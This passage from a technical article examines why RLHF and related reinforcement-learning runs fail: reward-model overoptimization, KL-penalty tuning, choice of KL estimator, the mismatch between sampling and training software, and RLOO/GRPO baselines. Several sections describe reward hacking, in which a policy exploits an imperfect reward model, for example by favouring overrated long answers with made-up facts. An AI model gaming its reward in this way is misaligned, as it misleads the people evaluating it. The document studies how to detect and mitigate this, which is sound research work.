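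Other items on these lists are hyperparameters rather than implementation details. The best reward cap, entropy threshold and batch size depend on the model and the task, as does whether to whiten rewards, so a library can offer defaults but they won't suit every case. Zheng's 10% example involves a choice of this kind, so better code would not have removed the sensitivity.

PPO can still be hard to train when the code is correct. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) attributes instability to giving each answer a single score, which fixing the code would not change. Huang's 12 runs are the best evidence that careful code can make PPO reproducible without tuning, but two of them failed, and they cover only one task with short answers.

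## How do the reward model and the KL penalty make runs fail?

PPO can produce a bad model even when the code is correct. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, the policy will learn to write them. Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy near answers that the reward model scores accurately. The policy can still learn the overrated answers if the penalty is too weak, but a penalty that is too strong stops it from learning.

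### Two failures that look alike

In some failed runs, the optimizer breaks down, and the policy gets worse even by the reward model's scores. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model to reason, describes a run without a KL penalty in which the policy's entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. With the penalty, the reward rose steadily.

In other failed runs, the optimizer works but the reward is wrong, a problem researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined.

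A reward curve can reveal a breakdown, but it can't distinguish an overoptimized run from a successful one. To tell breakdown from overoptimization, a team can save the policy at intervals and have an independent judge score each version. If the reward and the judge's score both fall, the optimizer has broken down. If the reward rises while the judge's score falls, the run is overoptimized, meaning the policy is exploiting the reward model. By this test, Mukobi's runs with a small β broke down, because their reward ended no higher than the starting model's. Huang's two failed summarization runs were overoptimized.

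Other measures are less useful for this purpose. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the gradient grew as reward hacking began, but it also grew before the collapse in *Beyond Precision*. A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs can also be misleading. Zheng and colleagues found that a reward model trained for 200 steps was about as accurate as one trained for a full epoch, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step model. On the pairs where their Chinese reward model's scores differed most from human preferences, it gave higher scores to longer answers, some of which contained made-up facts.

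The judge also needs to be independent of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank, but scores on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark dropped less. GPT-4 judges that benchmark, and the reward model had learned from GPT-4's preferences. Human judges can also share a reward model's mistakes. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), labelers favoured summaries that mostly copied whole sentences, possibly because copying was a quick sign of accuracy.

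### Where true quality turns down

The classic measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judgments, which would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the policy's gold score.

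The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao's team also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a'-b'd).$$

The coefficients depend on the proxy. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the points where true quality turns down:

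$$d^*_{\text{PPO}}=e^{\,a/b-1},\qquad d^*_{\text{best-of-}n}=\frac{a'}{2b'}.$$

For PPO, $a$ was about the same for every proxy size, while $b$ was smaller for larger proxies. The location of the peak is very sensitive to $b$. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.333$, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 55, and reducing $b$ by 10% moves the peak to about 106. The formula also implies that the gold score falls back to its starting value at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The formula fits poorly very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

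One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With $n = 10$, a small proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With $n = 100$, it selected a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Single prompts don't follow the average curve closely, and the gold score for this one was positive again at $n = 3{,}000$.

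More preference data reduced the problem, but proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not. A policy five times as large peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop changing sooner, which had the same effect as ending the run early. They warn that this result may depend on PPO's other settings, most of which they left at their defaults. The experiment also leaves out the errors people make when judging answers.

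### What later studies found

Gao's team found no clean formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. A team should therefore raise $K$ in line with $\log M$. Ten times as much data would justify an increase of only about 2.3.

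Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold scores. But they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so their budgets don't apply directly to PPO.

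Evidence on whether the KL penalty prevents overoptimization is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge model with no penalty and with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all five policies showed similar reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues, on the other hand, found a clear benefit when training 3-billion-parameter models with a variant of GRPO:

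| Method | Win rate against reference answers (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 26.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 44.2 |
| With KL penalty | 52.8 |
| With gradient regularization | 59.2 |

Every run, including those without a penalty, was stopped early based on its win rate during training, so the KL penalty must have done more in these runs than end training sooner. Gradient regularization penalises large gradients, which steers the policy toward regions where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. The idea is that very sharp peaks in the reward are often errors. Gradient regularization has its own settings, and it could make results worse if a reward model had a broad region of errors.

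Another approach is to make the reward harder to exploit. Ziegler's team kept collecting human comparisons during training and retrained the reward model on them. On Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a fixed reward model 71% of the time, but on simpler style tasks the retraining made no difference. Baldo and colleagues had a language model inspect the policy's answers during training and write penalties for behaviour that the reward model seemed to overrate, which allowed longer training before quality declined.

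*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging $n$ models reduces errors that differ at random between them, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, and models built from the same pretrained model are likely to share some.

### How β changes the optimal policy

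The standard RLHF objective has an exact solution. For reward $r$ and KL coefficient $\beta$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when two answers are compared:

$$\frac{\pi^*(B\mid x)}{\pi^*(A\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}\;e^{(r_B-r_A)/\beta}.$$

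Halving $\beta$ doubles the exponent, which squares the factor by which training shifts the odds. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and the reference model writes A 100 times as often as B. The reward model scores B 0.2 points higher than A, but B is really 1 point worse. The last column shows how much true reward the policy loses compared with always writing A.

| β | Shift in the odds of B | Probability of B | True reward lost |
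|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 35% | 0.35 |
| 0.025 | 2,981 | 97% | 0.97 |
| 0.0125 | 8.9 million | Over 99.9% | 1.00 |

Two halvings, from 0.1 to 0.025, turn a rare mistake into the usual answer. Monteiro Paes's team generalised this in 2026. If $\epsilon(x,y)$ is the reward model's error, the optimal policies for the learned and true rewards are related by

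$$\pi^*_{\text{learned}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi^*_{\text{true}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\epsilon(x,y)/\beta}.$$

They conclude that the loss in true reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\beta$, but only the policy's weight on overrated answers grows this way. The loss levels off once the policy writes little else, as the table shows. An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt does no harm, because it cancels. The result also describes a perfect optimizer, and PPO stayed well below the theoretical optimum in their experiments.

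With a very large $\beta$, by contrast, the policy hardly learns. At $\beta = 2$, scoring a full point higher multiplies an answer's odds by only 1.65. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, human ratings were poor at both $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 2$, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. A strong penalty also preserves the starting model's mistakes. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies reward hacking with automatically checked answers, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

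The safe range for $\beta$ depends on the reward model's quality. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, runs with the 70-billion-parameter reward model tolerated small values much better than runs with the 13-billion-parameter one. But even a perfect reward model wouldn't make a small $\beta$ safe, because the optimizer can still break down. This probably happened in Lin's runs, which collapsed when $\beta$ was below 0.05.

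### Why the same β means different things

Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, and the reward model's training loss doesn't set a standard scale for $r$. On pairs the model already orders correctly, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so longer training or more consistent labels can spread the scores out.

Suppose two reward models rank answers identically, but their scores have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. A $\beta$ of 0.05 is then 0.1 standard deviations for the first and 0.025 for the second. If B's advantage in the example above were 0.2 standard deviations, the optimal policy would generate B 7% of the time with the first reward model and 97% with the second.

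Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's answers. Dividing by the standard deviation makes values of $\beta$ comparable. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) only shifted the scores, as InstructGPT's developers later did. Shifting the scores leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Rescaling rewards during the run can change the effective penalty. PPO-max divides rewards by a standard deviation based on past batches and then subtracts the KL penalty. If the spread of scores shrinks as the policy improves, the same $\beta$ becomes a weaker penalty relative to the original scores. Rescaling also can't correct an inaccurate reward model, which may still need a larger $\beta$ than an accurate one.

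Ziegler's team had another reason to distrust a fixed $\beta$. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. In some experiments, they instead chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training:

$$e_t=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t-\text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\;0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

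With a target of 8 and a current divergence of 12, the relative error is 0.5. The formula caps it at 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. Doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 such adjustments, which is too slow to stop a collapse that happens within a few batches.

A target KL divergence doesn't depend on the reward scale, and it makes runs easier to compare. But someone still has to choose it, and the right value depends on the divergence at which true quality starts to fall. Two policies at the same divergence can also differ greatly in quality, because a policy can move away from the reference model without improving.

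### How the code estimates the penalty

Calculating the exact KL divergence would require summing over every possible answer, so the code estimates it from samples. For a sampled token, let $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be the ratio of its probabilities under the reference model and the policy. The two most common estimates are

$$K_1=-\log u,\qquad K_3=u-1-\log u.$$

$K_1$ and $K_3$ both estimate the KL divergence correctly on average, and $K_3$ usually varies less. But an accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient, depending on where the code uses it. PPO-based RLHF normally subtracts $K_1$ from the reward and treats it as a fixed number. GRPO made it common to add $K_3$ to the loss instead and differentiate it directly.

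In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared all four combinations. They trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on mathematics, using a method without a value model.

| Estimate | Position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| $K_1$ | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
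| $K_3$ | Loss | That of a different divergence | Stable |

With $K_1$ in the loss, the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model. With $K_3$ in the reward, the penalty can push the policy away from the reference model. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1 under the reference model and 0.001 under the policy. $K_1$ is −4.6, so subtracting it from the reward makes the token more likely and moves the policy back toward the reference model. $K_3$ is 94.4, so subtracting it makes the token even less likely. With $K_3$ in the loss, the average gradient is the same as in SFT on tokens drawn from the reference model, which may explain why this setup was stable.

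$K_1$ in the reward also gave better final models than $K_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative improvement for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. Both combinations remained stable when the policy generated answers several updates before training on them, but runs with $K_1$ in the loss, $K_3$ in the reward, or no penalty became unstable.

The choice of KL estimate matters less when the policy stays close to the reference model. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found similar results with different estimates in short mathematics runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The best choice may also depend on the type of model. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), training was unstable with $K_1$ and $K_3$ but stable with $K_2$, which is half the squared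 log-ratio. When $K_2$ is added to the loss, its gradient is correct on average.

Noise in the KL estimate also affects training. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces this noise by averaging over all possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the sampled one. This made RLHF runs more reliable and gave higher rewards at a low KL divergence.

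PPO's usual choice, $K_1$ in the reward, therefore has the best support, so the estimator probably explains few of the older PPO failures. Some recent developers avoid choosing an estimator by dropping the KL penalty. Ackermann's team notes that GLM-4.5 and Olmo did this for tasks with rule-based rewards, while Kimi kept the penalty for stability.

### Flaws that SFT inherits

SFT has no learned score for the model to exploit, but it trains the model to reproduce the flaws in its examples. Pretraining uses the same loss, and Zheng and colleagues say that models trained on low-quality text may make up facts or write toxic answers.

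RLHF can spread a flaw much further than SFT can. If 1% of the training answers to a prompt contain a false claim, an SFT model that fits those examples perfectly will repeat it about 1% of the time. In the two-answer example, RLHF with $\beta = 0.025$ raised the probability of a bad answer from 1% to 97%, although the reward model scored it only 0.2 points above the better one. Baldo's team saw patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most of the policy's answers in practice. SFT's flaws are therefore easier to predict from the data, but validation loss won't reveal them if the held-out examples contain the same mistakes.

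## Why can the sampling software destabilise training?

A run can fail because of how it generates answers, even with a good reward model and correct PPO code. Many teams sample with one program, an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, so data that the team believes to be on-policy come from a slightly different policy. Researchers call this the training–inference mismatch, and in 2025 it became a prominent explanation for training collapse. Ordinary SFT doesn't sample during training, so this mismatch can't occur.

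### How small differences add up

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose the sampler's log-probability is 0.0005 higher than the trainer's at every token. Over 10,000 tokens the gap reaches 5, so the answer is $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely under the sampler as under the trainer. If each gap were instead positive or negative at random, most would cancel, and the typical total would be $0.0005\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.05$, a ratio of about 1.05.

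In practice, the gaps between the two programs' log-probabilities don't cancel completely, because the sampler tends to pick tokens that it rates as more likely than the training program does. The average gap per token equals the KL divergence between the two programs' distributions, which is never negative. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) estimated this divergence on answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. It was 0.00064 per token for a dense 8-billion-parameter model and 0.0015 for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Even at the lower rate, the two log-probabilities of a 10,000-token answer would differ by 6.4 on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 600 in probability.

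### Where the differences come from

Most teams train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values but stores few digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16, which uses more of its bits for digits, the next number is about 1.00098.

**Kernels** are the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, and different kernels add numbers in different orders. Because of rounding, the order affects the result. In BF16, adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds back down, but adding 0.003 to itself first and then to 1 gives 1.0078. Inference engines generate one token at a time and trainers process whole answers at once, so they rarely add in the same order. A single program can also change its order when the batch size changes.

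In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each layer picks the top-scoring experts for each token. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding error can change which one is picked, and that can alter the output far more than the rounding error alone would. Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of routers chose different experts in the sampling and training programs, and 94% of tokens were sent to a different expert in at least one layer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that rounding explains the many small differences between the programs, while routing disagreements greatly amplify the rare large ones.

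**Stale weights.** In asynchronous training, the sampler keeps generating while the trainer updates the model, so a long answer may come from several versions of the weights. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate staleness from the software's contribution:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}}_{\text{software}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

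Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the sampler's probability and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the trainer's probability with the same weights. PPO's clipping may not account for the difference between them. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer gives it 0.12. If the trainer recomputes the old probability, the ratio starts at 1 and does not reflect the mismatch. If the code uses the sampler's value instead, the ratio starts at 1.2, which is already the usual clip limit.

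### Removing the mismatch

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) switched both programs from BF16 to FP16. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the mathematics problems that the DPPO experiments later reused. Before training, the model solved each problem between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should raise its accuracy close to 100%.

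With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. FP16 runs were stable and reached 99%. With FP16, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller, and the algorithms tested performed almost identically. BF16 training also became stable when the sampler used 32-bit numbers, which suggests that BF16 training was not harmful in itself. However, sampling then took nearly three times as long. The drawback of FP16 is that its narrow range can turn small gradients into zeros, so the code has to scale the loss up and the gradients back down.

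Changing the number format affects all the arithmetic, not just how closely the sampler and trainer agree. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learval via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a cleaner test, comparing vLLM with VeXact, a new sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with REINFORCE, the vLLM run deteriorated after step 280, and its score on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534.

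The same comparison with GRPO used a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM, it fell to nearly zero when the trainer recomputed the old probabilities and to about 0.4 when the trainer used the sampler's probabilities. The result held for three seeds.

For mixture-of-experts models, Ma's team removed only the routing disagreements between the sampler and the trainer. Their method, Rollout Routing Replay, records which experts the sampler used for each token and makes the trainer use the same ones. It halved the KL divergence between the two programs, to 0.00075, and slowed training by 3.45%. The table shows their GRPO runs on mathematics with one update per batch. "Capped weights" means truncated importance sampling, a correction explained below.

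| Starting model | Remedy | Best average score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | None | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| After SFT | Capped weights | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| After SFT | Routing replay | 71.8 | None in 180 steps |
| Base model | None | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| Base model | Capped weights | 69.2 | None in 180 steps |
| Base model | Routing replay | 70.7 | None in 180 steps |

Each row is a single run scored at its best checkpoint, so the gaps between the stable runs are weaker evidence than the collapses. Replay also prevented a collapse at about step 90 in software-engineering training.

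Zheng, Lin and colleagues point out that replay has a drawback, because the trainer then optimises a model with fixed experts instead of the experts the updated model would choose. In their tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, a plain policy gradient with importance sampling was the most stable method when each batch got one update. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and replay. *PR2* (2026) adds that the recorded routes become outdated as the router learns.

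### Correcting the gradient instead

Importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by the software factor, $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$, which compensates for the mismatch without removing it. If the sampler picks a token twice as often as the trainer would, that token gets a weight of one half. On average, this corrects for the mismatch in how each next token is chosen, but a token with a probability of 0.001 under the sampler and 0.1 under the trainer gets a weight of 100. Yu and colleagues measured these weights on a trained mixture-of-experts model and found that the upper bound on the gradient's error from sampling noise was more than twenty times as high with exact weights as with none.

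Developers therefore cap the weights (truncated importance sampling) or discard tokens whose weights are too extreme (masked importance sampling). Some apply the same rules to whole answers. All these methods reintroduce some bias and add a threshold to tune.

Tests of these corrections have given conflicting results. In Qi, Liu and colleagues' BF16 runs, capping token weights only delayed the collapse, while discarding whole answers with a ratio above 3 prevented it but made learning slow. In *Beyond Precision*, by Zhang and colleagues, capping token weights was the only correction that prevented collapse, and most of the others ended in a worse collapse than no correction. A combination of capped token weights and rejected answers closely tracked VeXact. A correction that stabilises training in one project may therefore fail in another.

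Even a perfect correction would leave another problem. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) argues that training improves the policy as the trainer computes it, but deployment uses the inference engine's version.

### Why the error grows

Rounding errors look like random noise that should average out over many updates. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain why they may not. Suppose every answer earns the same reward $R$, so there is nothing to learn. If the sampler gives token $k$ a probability $q_k$ and the trainer gives it $p_k$, the average gradient on its logit is

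$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[R\,(\mathbf{1}[k=a]-p_k)\big]=R\,(q_k-p_k).$$

If the trainer assigns probability $p_k=0.50$ and the sampler assigns $q_k=0.51$, a positive reward pushes $p_k$ toward 0.51. SFT on another model's examples has the same gradient, but $q_k$ is fixed, so the push stops once $p_k$ reaches it. In reinforcement learning, the sampler receives the new weights after each update. If its rounding still adds 0.01, $q_k$ rises to 0.52 when $p_k$ reaches 0.51, and $p_k$ never reaches $q_k$. This would explain why SFT can learn from a completely different model while reinforcement learning can collapse because of rounding errors.

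Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, subtracts this drift from the gradient. They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model whose sampler stored its numbers in very few bits. In the harshest setting, training accuracy reached 30% with score centering and 12% with capped weights, and every other method ended below 5%. But with an ordinary 8-bit sampler, uncorrected training stayed stable for 800 steps and reached 58%. They suggest that mild mismatch needs more updates to do damage. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) found that score centering can degrade as the sampler's weights get staler.

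Zhang and colleagues blame the optimisation. In their collapsed run described earlier, the mismatch grew with the gradient noise and surged as accuracy fell. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low. By their analysis, halving the learning rate roughly halves the progress per update but cuts the damage from noise to a quarter.

A low learning rate from the start wastes the early steps, when training is still healthy, so they lower the rate over time and use the jump in answer length as a warning to set the schedule. Their scheduler halves the rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which answers lengthen. On the 4-billion-parameter model, answers lengthened at about step 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps kept training stable, but 250 only delayed the collapse. On an 8-billion-parameter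 model, answers lengthened at about step 90, and an interval of 160 worked best. The 1.8 rule is therefore based on two related models.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, argue that bias matters more than noise. They started from a stable set-up on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and changed the weight of certain tokens in the objective. A 20% increase in weight for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made the mismatch grow, and larger increases made it grow faster. Reducing the weight of these tokens also made it grow, but random weights that averaged 1 did not.

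They call the effect objective-level hacking, in which the distorted weights add an unintended goal to the objective and training optimises for it. They say clipping can cause the same distortion because it removes some tokens from the objective. Lowering the upper clip limit from 1.28 to 1.2 was associated with faster growth of the mismatch. Over the same number of updates, the mismatch rose by 2% in a dense model and 88% in the mixture-of-experts model.

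### Root cause or symptom?

Qi, Liu and colleagues call floating-point precision the root cause of the mismatch. Zhang's team disagree, because their FP16 run collapsed much as the BF16 run had, and the learning-rate scheduler stabilised both. The FP16 collapse is good evidence that precision is not the complete explanation. It is weaker evidence against the mismatch as a cause, because FP16 reduces the mismatch without removing it.

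The success of a lower learning rate doesn't establish the cause either, since smaller updates would also slow the drift that Marek and Ryabinin describe. Dong's experiment with random weights makes noise alone a less likely cause, but that noise was artificial and may differ from the noise in Zhang's gradients.

VeXact provides the strongest evidence. Removing the mismatch and changing nothing else prevented collapse, so the mismatch was a cause in those runs. The mismatch can also grow during training, and Zhang's and Dong's results show that the learning rate and the objective affect how fast it does. The most plausible explanation is a feedback loop in which the software introduces a small error and the optimisation enlarges it. Running Zhang's models on VeXact would show whether they can still collapse without the mismatch.

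### Finding the fault

A team can measure the mismatch by comparing the two programs' probabilities for the same tokens before each update. In Qi, Liu and colleagues' experiments, the mismatch always grew before a collapse. The KL divergence between the new and old policies, which PPO code usually logs, is a less reliable warning sign. In the vLLM run with recomputed probabilities, that divergence stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

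Reproducing a failure on a large model takes a lot of compute. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses smaller copies, made by removing most of the experts and keeping the rest of the architecture. For DeepSeek-V3.2, keeping 16 of 256 experts per layer reduced the compute needed for a training step by a factor of 33.

They then deliberately introduced two faults in experiments on grade-school mathematics problems. Lowering the precision of the sampler's log-probabilities increased the mismatch and the KL divergence in both Qwen3-30B-A3B and its 48-expert copy. Switching off the policy's updates stopped the reward from improving in both models, as it would in any model. The experiments show that a small copy can reproduce a known fault, but they do not show whether it would reveal an unknown one. Removing experts may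 also change how often near-ties occur in the routers. The 48-expert copy solved only 48% of the problems, compared with 93.5% for the original.

### What carries over to preference-based RLHF

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, number puzzles and programming, where software can check the answer. The runs mostly used GRPO or REINFORCE with no value model, and many allowed answers of 8,000 tokens or more. None of the experiments above trained on a reward model fitted to human preferences.

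The problem is much smaller for short answers. At the rate Ma's team measured for a dense model, one of Huang's 53-token summaries would be about 3% more likely under the sampler than under the trainer. For the mixture-of-experts model, it would be about 8% more likely. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the worst-case error in the gradient grows with the square of the answer's length. If the mismatch per token is the same, the worst-case error is about 24,000 times smaller for 53 tokens than for 8,192.

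Short answers don't remove the risk, however, because drift acts on individual tokens and can accumulate over many updates. Huang's summarization runs made 7,800 updates, far more than most of the collapsed runs described here. The value model and KL penalty in standard RLHF may help. Marek and Ryabinin note that an exact value model would cancel the drift on average, though real ones are far from exact. The KL penalty, which Zhang's and Dong's teams left out, could limit how far the policy drifts.

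The mismatch is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the older PPO failures that Mukobi's and Lin's teams reported. Both teams trained dense models, and their results depended heavily on $\beta$. The mismatch is a more serious concern for teams that now train mixture-of-experts assistants on long answers, or sample with low-precision or stale weights. Using a learned reward would not prevent it, because the two programs compute different probabilities for the same answer whatever score it receives.

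## Does removing the value model make tuning easier?

PPO's value model has its own learning rate, loss weight and starting point, and poor predictions from it can ruin a run. RLOO and GRPO instead generate several answers to each prompt and compare each answer's score with the scores of the others. Removing the value model leaves fewer settings to tune, but the remaining ones can still determine whether a run succeeds.

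### How RLOO and GRPO set the baseline

RLOO is short for REINFORCE leave-one-out. For each prompt, the policy writes $k$ answers. The code scores each answer with the reward model and subtracts its KL penalty, which gives a total $R_i$. The baseline for each answer is the average total of the other answers:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

The code multiplies the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability by $\hat{A}_i$ and averages over the $k$ answers. Each answer's baseline excludes its own score, so the baseline adds noise to the gradient but doesn't bias it. Compared with knowing the expected reward exactly, using this baseline doubles the variance of the advantage when $k=2$, where the baseline is a single score, and raises it by a third when $k=4$.

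GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, compares each score with the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The code applies PPO's clipped objective to each token, then averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. It puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

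Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, and ignore KL penalties. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the other three, which is 1/3 for an answer that scored 1 and 2/3 for an answer that scored 0. GRPO uses the mean and standard deviation of all four scores, which are both 0.5. The second row of the table shows the effect of shrinking the gap between good and bad answers to 0.01.

| Scores | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
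|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.67, −0.67, −0.67, 0.67 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.0067, −0.0067, −0.0067, 0.0067 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it pushes the policy just as hard for a reward gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 1. A reward model can produce gaps that small, and they may be only noise. The division also affects pass-or-fail rewards. If one of eight answers is wrong, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for each wrong answer when four are wrong. RLOO gives −1 and −0.57 in the same two cases. GRPO therefore puts relatively more weight than RLOO does on problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

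Dividing by the standard deviation also helps with tuning, because doubling every reward score leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The right β therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the reward model's scores, whereas in PPO it does.

*Part I*, a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques on Qwen3 models, tested the division by the standard deviation on mathematics problems. On easy problems, the policy soon gave answers with nearly identical scores, so the standard deviation became very small. Dividing by it inflated the gradients and destabilised training, and leaving out the division helped. On hard problems, where the scores stayed spread out, leaving it out made little difference.

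The best variant subtracted the group's mean reward but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Lite PPO combines this normalization with equal weight for every token and, despite its name, has no value model. A small pretrained model kept improving under Lite PPO, but under GRPO and DAPO it peaked and then quickly collapsed. The experiments used a single seed, but they show that a run can collapse without a value model.

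### The case against PPO's extra parts

Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that RLHF needs few of PPO's components. After the first token of an answer, their Llama model gave about 60% of the probability to the most likely next token and more than 90% to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. They also saw no need to estimate the value of partial answers, because the reward model scores only complete ones.

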